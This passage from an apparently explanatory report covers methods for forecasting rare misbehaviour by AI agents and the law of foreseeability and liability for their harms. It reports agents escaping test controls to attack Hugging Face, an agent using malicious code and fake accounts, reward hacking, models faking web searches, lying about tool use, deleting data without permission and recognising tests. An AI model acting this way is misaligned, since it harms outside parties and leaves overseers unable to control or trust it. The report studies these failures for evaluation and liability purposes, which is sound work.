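They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, but the forecasts that were far off were mostly for probabilities so small that the absolute error was under 2 percentage points. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores,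 had an average error of a factor of about 250 and gave too low a forecast 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a developer think that a model is safe.

In a second test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 sets of background instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely answer.

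Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when a query fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than a popular product receives.

A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), tries to measure rare behaviour more directly. It uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for the difference in how likely the two versions are to give each answer. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the real model gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The paper estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples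 from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

The correction fails if the unsafe version misbehaves differently from the real one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that a failure the unsafe version seldom produces gets an enormous weight when it appears, which makes the estimate unstable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that some methods wrongly return zero for the rarest events. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling also causes many failures on purpose, which may be dangerous if the agent can do real damage. Its alternative is to fine-tune models so that the extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues forecasts their risk more accurately.

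A weakness of extrapolation is that it depends on a few extreme scores. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checking whether an estimate stays the same when the researcher changes the cut-off for extreme scores.

### The same model on new tasks

A model's average score on a benchmark does not show which questions it will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, predict results on individual questions by rating what each one demands. They wrote 18 scales, for abilities such as logical reasoning, for areas of knowledge, and for features such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. They then used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

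A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4, even if its other abilities are high. For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 language models, using the ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these predictors with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a predictor based on word embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as numbers.

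The table shows how often each predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

All three did well on familiar tasks, but the demand ratings lost the least accuracy on new ones. The probabilities predicted from these ratings were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks. Reasoning models were harder to predict on those benchmarks, and the prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the benchmarks contained few questions hard enough to challenge o1. Today's models are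 much stronger, so predicting their failures would require even harder questions.

These were single questions, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies a similar approach to coding agents. It predicts success from the model, the software around it and features of the task, and its predictions are useful for new tasks and new combinations of model and software. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks to estimate how hard a task is before any agent tries it. The data contain an average of only 1.2 attempts per pairing of agent and task, so a recorded failure could mean that the agent always fails at that task or that it was unlucky once.

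### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Asking a model what it would do takes much less effort than testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) checks how well this works on nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each set measured how often a model showed the behaviour under many conditions, and the paper compares these rates with forecasts from several sources. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they were unrelated.

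| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
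| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Extra information helped, but asking models about themselves gave no advantage over asking about AI agents in general. It also introduced a bias, with models putting their own rate 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's when a high rate would be harmful. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not significantly better at predicting themselves.

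Other models' behaviour was the best predictor of a model's actions on average, but not in every case. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking but −0.09 for one set of agent tasks, on which models differed greatly from one another. Self-knowledge would be most useful on such tasks, but the models' own forecasts reached a correlation of at most 0.15 there. This may be partly because the models saw only how each task began, even when they were given the exact test questions.

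Some earlier work was more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models fine-tuned to predict that same behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning can improve a model's forecasts of the behaviour it was trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the model behaved before the training.

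### The next training run

To forecast the next training run, a developer can use a prediction interval. If past runs have an average score and a standard deviation of s, the interval for one more run is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of past runs. The 1 under the square root covers the new run's own variation, and 1/n covers the uncertainty in the average. With five past runs, t is 2.776 for a 95% interval and the square root is 1.095, so the interval extends about 3s to each side. A confidence interval for the average would extend only 1.24s. More training runs narrow the prediction interval to about 2s, but no further, because the next run will still differ from the average.

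With three past runs, the prediction interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. Chen and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight model with three random seeds. Accuracy averaged 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so a fourth run should score between about 66% and 71%, above the model's 65.4% before training. Answer length averaged 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076, which gives a range from about 3,900 to 14,600. The average before training, 7,952 tokens, falls within that range, so a developer could not predict whether the next run would make answers longer or shorter.

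The formula assumes that results follow a bell curve. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, some training runs never learned to reward hack and the others were hacking almost every time by the end, so an interval centred on the average hacking rate would describe neither group.

The formula also assumes that the developer repeats the training procedure. If the developer changes the data, the reward or the size of the model, the past runs no longer come from the same distribution as the new run. Training more models with the old procedure only makes the estimates for that procedure more precise. The developer can instead test the new model after training and before release.

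### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI predicts how often a new model will misbehave once released. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts how often the new answers contain each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

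The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test covered forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed these forecasts after the model's release, because they included a later change to the software, but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the categories where the researchers could also use OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that caused trouble in the past, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a high correlation is easier to achieve when some behaviours are thousands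 of times more common than others, and it doesn't show that each forecast was close.

The simulation was not significantly more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. That assumption was more accurate for 9 of the 20 behaviours. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

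The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since 100,000 answers at the actual rate would contain about 35 cases. Williams and colleagues found that the simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough. They estimate that with a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

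A behaviour also has to occur at least once in the simulation for anyone to find it. For 100,000 answers, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.003%, which is roughly the threshold OpenAI used for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. Checks of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind above the threshold, as predicted. But a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

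Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's private data. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were within a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tool use. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so it has few situations where such behaviour could occur.

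Simulating an agent is harder because its actions change files and other systems, and an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live ones. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the results of tool calls. When that model had a copy of the code, a record of the original session and examples of past results, a separate model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was only 11.6%.

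OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol working as a coding agent inside the company. The simulation predicted more frequent serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting data without permission, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. This is encouraging, but the card does not give the separate figures needed to judge how close the forecast was. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks.

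### What makes forecasts fail

A forecast can fail because people change how they use the model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' background instructions during these periods, so changes in use may explain only part of the variation. Simulated tools can hide other differences. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation that runs 100 test conversations with a customer-service agent in under ten minutes. It caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers, but the simulated versions of tools that change data returned invented results, so the tests did not cover delays or side effects in the real systems.

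Models that recognise tests may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test sessions as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones, which is a major advantage of the method.

Forecasts based on one agent at a time can fail when agents influence each other. If each agent in an attack leads an average of 0.5 others to join, an attack started by one agent will involve two on average. With an average of 0.9, it will involve ten, and with 1 or more, it can keep spreading until few agents are left to join. Tests on isolated agents measure only how often an agent starts an attack, so they would have missed most of what happened in the Hugging Face attack, where participation rose sharply after one agent found a way in.

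Even without contact, copies of one model can fail together because they share the same weaknesses. If n copies each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

With 1,000 copies and a failure rate of 1%, the expected number of failures is 10. The standard deviation is about 3 if failures are independent, but about 32 if the correlation between them is 0.1. The forecast of the average is the same in both cases, but an operator who plans for at most 20 failures is safe only in the first case.

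Using models from several companies reduces this risk only if the models fail in different situations. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models often reward hack in the same situations, since each model's rates closely followed the others'. But the study compared rates across kinds of situation and did not measure whether different models fail on the same attempt.

### Forecasting from goals

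An agent's result can be easier to predict than its steps. A weak chess player facing a strong program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. Suppose an agent makes ten choices, each between two options that work equally well. A forecaster has a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming the whole sequence, yet can be certain of the result. Knowing a capable agent's goal may therefore be more useful than knowing what it did last time.

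The difficulty is identifying the goal. Both "go to the coin" and "go to the far right" fitted everything the CoinRun agents did in training, and a forecaster who picked the first would have been wrong about the new levels. Asking a model about its values does not solve the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar described situations as conflicts between the model's stated values, its forecasts of its own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.09 with what it did.

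The Hugging Face attack shows how much a forecast depends on identifying the agents' goal correctly. A forecaster who thought the agents aimed to solve their tasks as instructed would have expected no attack. One who thought they aimed for a high score might have expected them to look for the automated scorer, as nearly all the agents in METR's sample did, but would probably not have guessed that they would look for it on another company's servers.

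A proposed goal is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test in situations where rival goals would lead to different results, as they did by moving the coin. Even knowing an agent's goal does little to help predict the harm it might cause while pursuing it. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve a flag, and the harm lay in its use of malicious code and fake accounts to do so. To forecast such harm, developers need to estimate how often an agent will take particular types of action, such as contacting people outside its task.

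### What a useful forecast states

A forecast is only useful if someone can later check whether it was right. The system card for GPT-5.6 gives most of what is needed in one of its forecasts:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Conditions | Text-only ChatGPT conversations with users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models |
| Event | An answer that the automated grader labels as breaking the harassment policy |
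| Rate | 8.6 per 100,000 answers |
| Uncertainty | A simulation of the previous model was off by a factor of 1.2 for the typical category, and by more for rarer ones |

Forecasters also have to measure the event the same way throughout. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation software after making them.

An estimate of an agent's failure rate should include the uncertainty from both chance and differences between the test and real use. If a report gives a failure rate of 0% without the number of attempts, readers can't work out even the uncertainty from chance. With no failures in 20 independent attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With none in 10,000, the upper limit is 0.03%.

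## When is harm from an unpredictable agent foreseeable in law?

Harm can be foreseeable in law even if nobody could have predicted the act that caused it. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of the same general kind, so the answer depends on how broadly the court describes what happened. Few cases about AI agents have reached judgment, and legal scholars disagree about whether the existing rules are good enough. In California, a defendant cannot escape liability just by showing that an AI system acted on its own.

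### What a negligence claim involves

Negligence law deals with harm from carelessness. A claimant usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives the example of a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. The family might sue the agent's developer, the hospital or both.

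In the United States, foreseeability can matter at three stages of the family's claim against the developer:

- At the duty stage, a judge decides whether the developer owed the patient any care at all. In most states this depends partly on whether harm to the patient was foreseeable.
- At the breach stage, a jury considers how likely and how serious the harm would have looked beforehand, and what precautions the developer could have taken.
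- At the causation stage, the jury first asks whether the patient would have lived if the developer had been careful. It then asks whether the death was the same general sort of harm as the risk the developer carelessly created. American lawyers call this second question proximate cause, and English lawyers call it remoteness.

The jury has to judge the developer by what the developer knew, or should have known, at the time. Not knowing about a problem is therefore no excuse if a reasonable developer would have run the tests that revealed it.

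At the breach stage, the risk matters more than the injury that occurred. Abungu repeats the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi's example of two equally drunk friends who each drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both are equally negligent. Similarly, two companies that release equally untested agents are equally careless, even if only one agent hurts someone.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

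Harm can be foreseeable in law even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

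The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result a year later in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid at a factory, and a minute or two later a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the employer was not liable. They could have described both events as "burns from hot liquid", and the man would then probably have won.

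Two courts can disagree about whether harm was foreseeable on the same facts. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left an abandoned boat on its land. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them, paralysing him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that children might climb on the boat and fall through rotten wood. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and found the council liable.

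American courts have also found harm foreseeable when it came from a strange chain of events. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable. But in *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), the best-known American case on the subject, a railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position.

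The same choice of description arises with AI agents, as the attack on Hugging Face shows.

| Description of the event | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents coordinate on a message board and break into Hugging Face | Almost certainly not |
| Agents in a hacking test get out and attack another company | It depends on what the developer knew about its models and its test environment |
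| An AI system causes harm | Yes, but this is true of nearly every AI system |

Evidence from the developer's earlier tests and incidents matters only under the middle description, because under the first and last the outcome is the same whatever the evidence shows.

### How much care a foreseeable risk requires

A risk can be foreseeable and still too small to require any precaution. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck a woman on the road outside. Players had hit balls onto that road about six times in roughly 30 years. The House of Lords accepted that such an accident was foreseeable, but held that the club was not negligent because it was so unlikely.

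The American judge Learned Hand turned this kind of reasoning into a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was on board. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose an agent commits one harmful act in every 20,000 tasks, and each such act costs someone $50,000. If the agent does a million tasks a year, its developer should expect 50 harmful acts and a total loss of $2.5 million. A precaution that prevents all of them for $400,000 a year is worth taking, so leaving it out would be negligent even if the developer can't tell which tasks will go wrong.

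Few precautions prevent every harm, but this one would be worth its cost if it prevented more than 8 of the 50 harmful acts, because eight of them cost $400,000, as much as the precaution. Even if the forecast were fairly poor and the real rate were a fifth of the estimate, the expected loss would be $500,000, which is still more than the precaution costs.

A small test would be weak evidence of safety, because an agent with this failure rate would complete 1,000 test tasks without a harmful act about 95% of the time. The precaution is worthwhile unless the true rate is below one in 125,000, and by the rule of three, showing that would take about 375,000 tasks without a harmful act. A developer who skipped the precaution after only 1,000 such tasks would have weak grounds for saying that the risk was too small to matter.

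The formula is a guide, and juries do not have to calculate anything. Some scholars object that it treats injuries as costs to weigh against profits. Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argues that companies should prevent physical harm as far as they reasonably can, even where comparing costs would let them do less.

### Are agents too unpredictable for negligence law?

The legal writer Curtis Karnow doubts that negligence can deal with truly autonomous robots. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, summarise his argument. A complicated robot interacts with a complicated environment, and small changes in either can have large effects, so neither the robot's actions nor the resulting harm is foreseeable in the way the law requires. Negligence and the main alternatives to it all rely on foreseeability to some extent, so victims could have no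 claim. Erdélyi and Erdélyi agree that the argument holds for some machine-learning systems, and propose a compensation scheme that the industry would at least partly fund.

Measurements of AI agents support only part of this argument. When coding agents repeated the same task, small differences did lead to different results, but the agents' overall scores stayed steady. To decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, a developer needs to know only how often harm occurs overall.

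Karnow's doubt is more convincing for situations that nobody has tested, and for groups of agents that influence one another. Even there, developers may foresee the kind of harm but misjudge how common it is. OpenAI, for example, had listed "calculator hacking" in advance but greatly underestimated how often it would occur. If it had caused harm, OpenAI could hardly have called that unforeseeable, though it could have argued that its low forecast made precautions look unnecessary.

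Other scholars think ordinary negligence law is adequate. According to Abungu, Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that a developer or user can be liable if a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen the category of harm. On this view, AI calls for small adjustments to the law rather than a new system. Erdélyi and Erdélyi report that F. Patrick Hubbard, using reasoning like Hand's, similarly concludes that existing American law already balances safety against innovation fairly well. Gabriel Weil wants judges to read foreseeability broadly when they consider proximate cause, so that a developer is liable if the general risk was predictable.

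Evidence from repeated tests fits this view well, since it shows that categories of failure often have measurable rates, but nobody knows in advance which category a court will choose. The judges in *Jolley* disagreed about how broadly to define the foreseeable harm from a rotting boat, and judges are likely to disagree more about software. A claimant also needs an estimate of P to use Hand's reasoning, and usually only the developer has the data.

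### Abungu's proposal to fix the category in advance

Abungu thinks the most urgent problem is at the duty stage, where a judge can dismiss a claim before any jury hears it. At this stage, Oregon courts effectively presume that harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska courts also start from a duty of care but may set it aside for public policy reasons. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case.

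In the hospital example, a New York court might expect the family to show that this particular scheduling error was foreseeable. The developer could reply that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the interaction between its agent and the hospital's data that caused the error. If the judge agreed, the claim would fail.

Under Abungu's proposal, which is not yet law, such courts would treat personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as a broad category that is always foreseeable at the duty stage. The family's case would then go to a jury, which would decide whether the developer had been careful enough and whether the death was too remote. Courts in states like Iowa would keep their presumption and set it aside only for extraordinary reasons, such as national security. Oregon courts would change nothing.

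The proposal rests on the claim that developers choose to build unpredictable systems. They choose large neural networks over simpler programs that people can inspect, because the networks perform better. They also specify a reward and let the agent find its own way to earn it, instead of writing rules for every decision. Abungu argues that it would be unfair to let developers use this unpredictability as a defence.

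Some of an agent's variation is the developer's choice. Developers can remove the randomness from a language model's output, though this slows the model somewhat and does not always make an agent more reliable. Variation between situations is harder to remove, because no developer can train an agent on everything it will encounter. A simple rule-based program would be more predictable, but it could not do most of the work people want agents to do. The choice is therefore often between releasing a somewhat unpredictable agent and releasing none. A developer can reasonably be held responsible for that choice too, but the decision to release an agent does not show that a safer, equally useful design was available.

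The scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that people cannot take precautions against something they cannot anticipate, so a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries would burden them heavily without making anyone safer. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability later in the case, and that the change would at least let more victims be heard.

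The category would cover almost every personal injury, so in practice most disputes would move to the breach stage. But it covers only personal injury, so it would probably exclude the attack on Hugging Face and Claude Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code, which are among the clearest known examples of agents acting against outsiders.

### Does a published failure rate make harm foreseeable?

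A developer that publishes a rate of one harmful act in 20,000 tasks can hardly claim later that such acts were unforeseeable. The rate is weaker evidence if the agent was tested in one setting, such as an office, and used in another, such as a hospital, or if the harm came from a later version of the agent. In either case, the claimant would have to argue that a reasonable developer would have tested again.

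Publishing a rate therefore increases developers' legal risk, which may discourage them from measuring it. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people best able to foresee harm from AI have the least incentive to look for it. Ordinary people are poor at predicting AI because they expect it to behave like a person. Rane's main example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. The car had not learned to recognise people who cross the road away from a crossing. A human driver would not make that mistake, so neither the pedestrian nor the public had reason to expect it, but the developer could have found it by testing.

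Suppose that measuring the failure rate in the earlier example costs $200,000. A developer that tests the agent and then takes the $400,000 precaution spends $600,000 a year. A developer that does neither causes $2.5 million of harm but pays only for the claims it loses, so it saves money if it expects to pay for less than 24% of that harm. Courts can reduce this incentive not to test by asking what the developer should have known, but a claimant may struggle to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran one.

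Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that nobody should use AI for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough tests, letting independent testers try the system on a representative sample of its real uses, and sharing the data and code, if necessary only with trusted outsiders. Using the system for a new purpose would require a new review. A developer that had not tested its system would begin the case at a disadvantage, so developers would no longer be better off not knowing the risks.

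Rane overstates the problem in two places. Engineers have found ways to remove the variation between identical attempts that Rane says the hardware makes inescapable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, for instance, gives expected rates for specific kinds of misbehaviour, although Rane claims that the main AI companies publish no tests of how their systems can go wrong. Published tests are still selective, and outsiders can rarely repeat them.

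If a rule rewards publication, courts also need to distinguish good tests from poor ones. Rane suggests that they ask whether the test cases were representative and whether the developer left out unfavourable results. They would also need to ask how many attempts there were, whether these were independent, and whether the model detected that it was being tested.

Publication can also move responsibility to other people. If a developer warns a hospital that its agent sometimes ranks urgent patients too low, the hospital can also foresee the harm and may be negligent if it does not check the agent's decisions.

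### Developers, deployers and users

The developer builds the agent, the deployer puts it to work in a business or service, and the user gives it tasks. Each may know different things and be able to take different precautions. With the same failure rate and loss as before, their expected losses might be:

| Party | Tasks a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1,000,000 | $2.5 million |
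| Deployer | 50,000 | $125,000 |
| User | 200 | $500 |

The $400,000 precaution makes sense only for the developer. The deployer might reasonably pay $20,000 for staff to approve risky actions, if this prevented at least a sixth of its expected loss. A user would be expected only to read the warnings and look over important results.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, is the first comprehensive guide to how English law treats these parties. The taskforce is a group of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the guide is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

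The taskforce sees no need for special rules on AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that developers and deployers are very likely to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". As in *Hughes*, the test is whether the kind of act was foreseeable. Much would also depend on what the system can do, how much autonomy it has, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

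Whittaker, who was in the expert group that advised on the statement, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a company that builds an application for a narrow purpose is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A company that supplies a general-purpose model is usually not liable if others put it to unforeseeable or poorly tested uses. This makes sense for a model that thousands of businesses adapt in their own ways, but some companies also build applications on their own models. OpenAI, for example, makes a coding agent that runs on its general-purpose model, so it knows a good deal about how that agent will act.

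Developers may also take on responsibility after release. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* highlights the taskforce's view that software updates can be a sign that an application developer has assumed a duty of care. An update can also change how often an agent fails, so a developer that relies on tests of the old version may not be taking enough care.

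Professionals who deploy AI, such as doctors and lawyers, must use reasonable skill and care when they rely on it. Whittaker notes that they could be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, for failing to check its output, or for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. The required level of care will therefore change as agents improve.

The taskforce expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm to others. If the user is harmed, a court can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault, for instance if the user ignored warnings or did not step in when errors first appeared. The court cannot reduce the damages to zero because of the user's fault. Developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses their system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent misuse they should have stopped.

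Describing harm broadly does not settle how to divide the blame between these parties. Yao (2026) makes this objection in *Acting with AI* with the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

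Both Heyneman and the developer could have foreseen that an agent with broad instructions might commit its user to something unwanted. A court could conclude from this that each of them should have taken some care, but not which of them should have taken more. Yao would look at where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, and whether it asked for confirmation. Hand's reasoning supports a similar answer, since requiring confirmation before large payments puts little burden on a developer and protects every user.

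### California's rule on autonomy

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, addresses one part of this problem. As Yao explains, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. In the hospital example, neither the developer nor the hospital could win by saying that the agent made the decision.

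The rule does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that someone else was more at fault. For example, a developer could present evidence that careful testing had never produced a similar error. In practice, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable may differ little from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, because the claim that "the agent did something nobody could have predicted" is partly about autonomy and partly about foreseeability. Courts will have to decide how much of that claim the law allows.

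### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. Foreseeability is central to the state's account of what happened, even though the state is not suing for negligence.

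The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents had escaped and misused other companies' resources in the weeks before, and that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. Yet the complaint states that the models "do not behave predictably". The two claims are compatible if the state means that some attack of this kind was likely, even though nobody could have known its target or method.

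Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Only incidents that happened before the attack are relevant to what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. If many of them did, they would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected another.

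No court has yet ruled on these allegations. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems, and METR's investigators independently confirmed the attack. Neither source settles whether OpenAI should have expected this.

OpenAI said in August that it was isolating its tests more strictly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. When California sued, the company said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). These measures suggest that precautions were available, but they don't show what those precautions would have cost before the attack or how much risk OpenAI could have seen then.

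The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public and return any improper profits. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. Because the state did not plead negligence, the court could decide the case without ruling on how broadly a jury should describe an agent's acts.

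## Who is liable when nobody was careless, and how is it proved?

A victim can sometimes get compensation even if nobody was careless. The main route is product liability, which depends on whether a product was defective. New EU rules extend it to AI software from December 9, 2026, but only for certain kinds of harm to individuals. A company may also have to honour what its agent promises or agrees to. Either way, victims need evidence of what the agent did and what caused it, and replaying the task once rarely provides that.

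### A case in which everyone took care

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), illustrates the problem with an invented case. The paper summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community.

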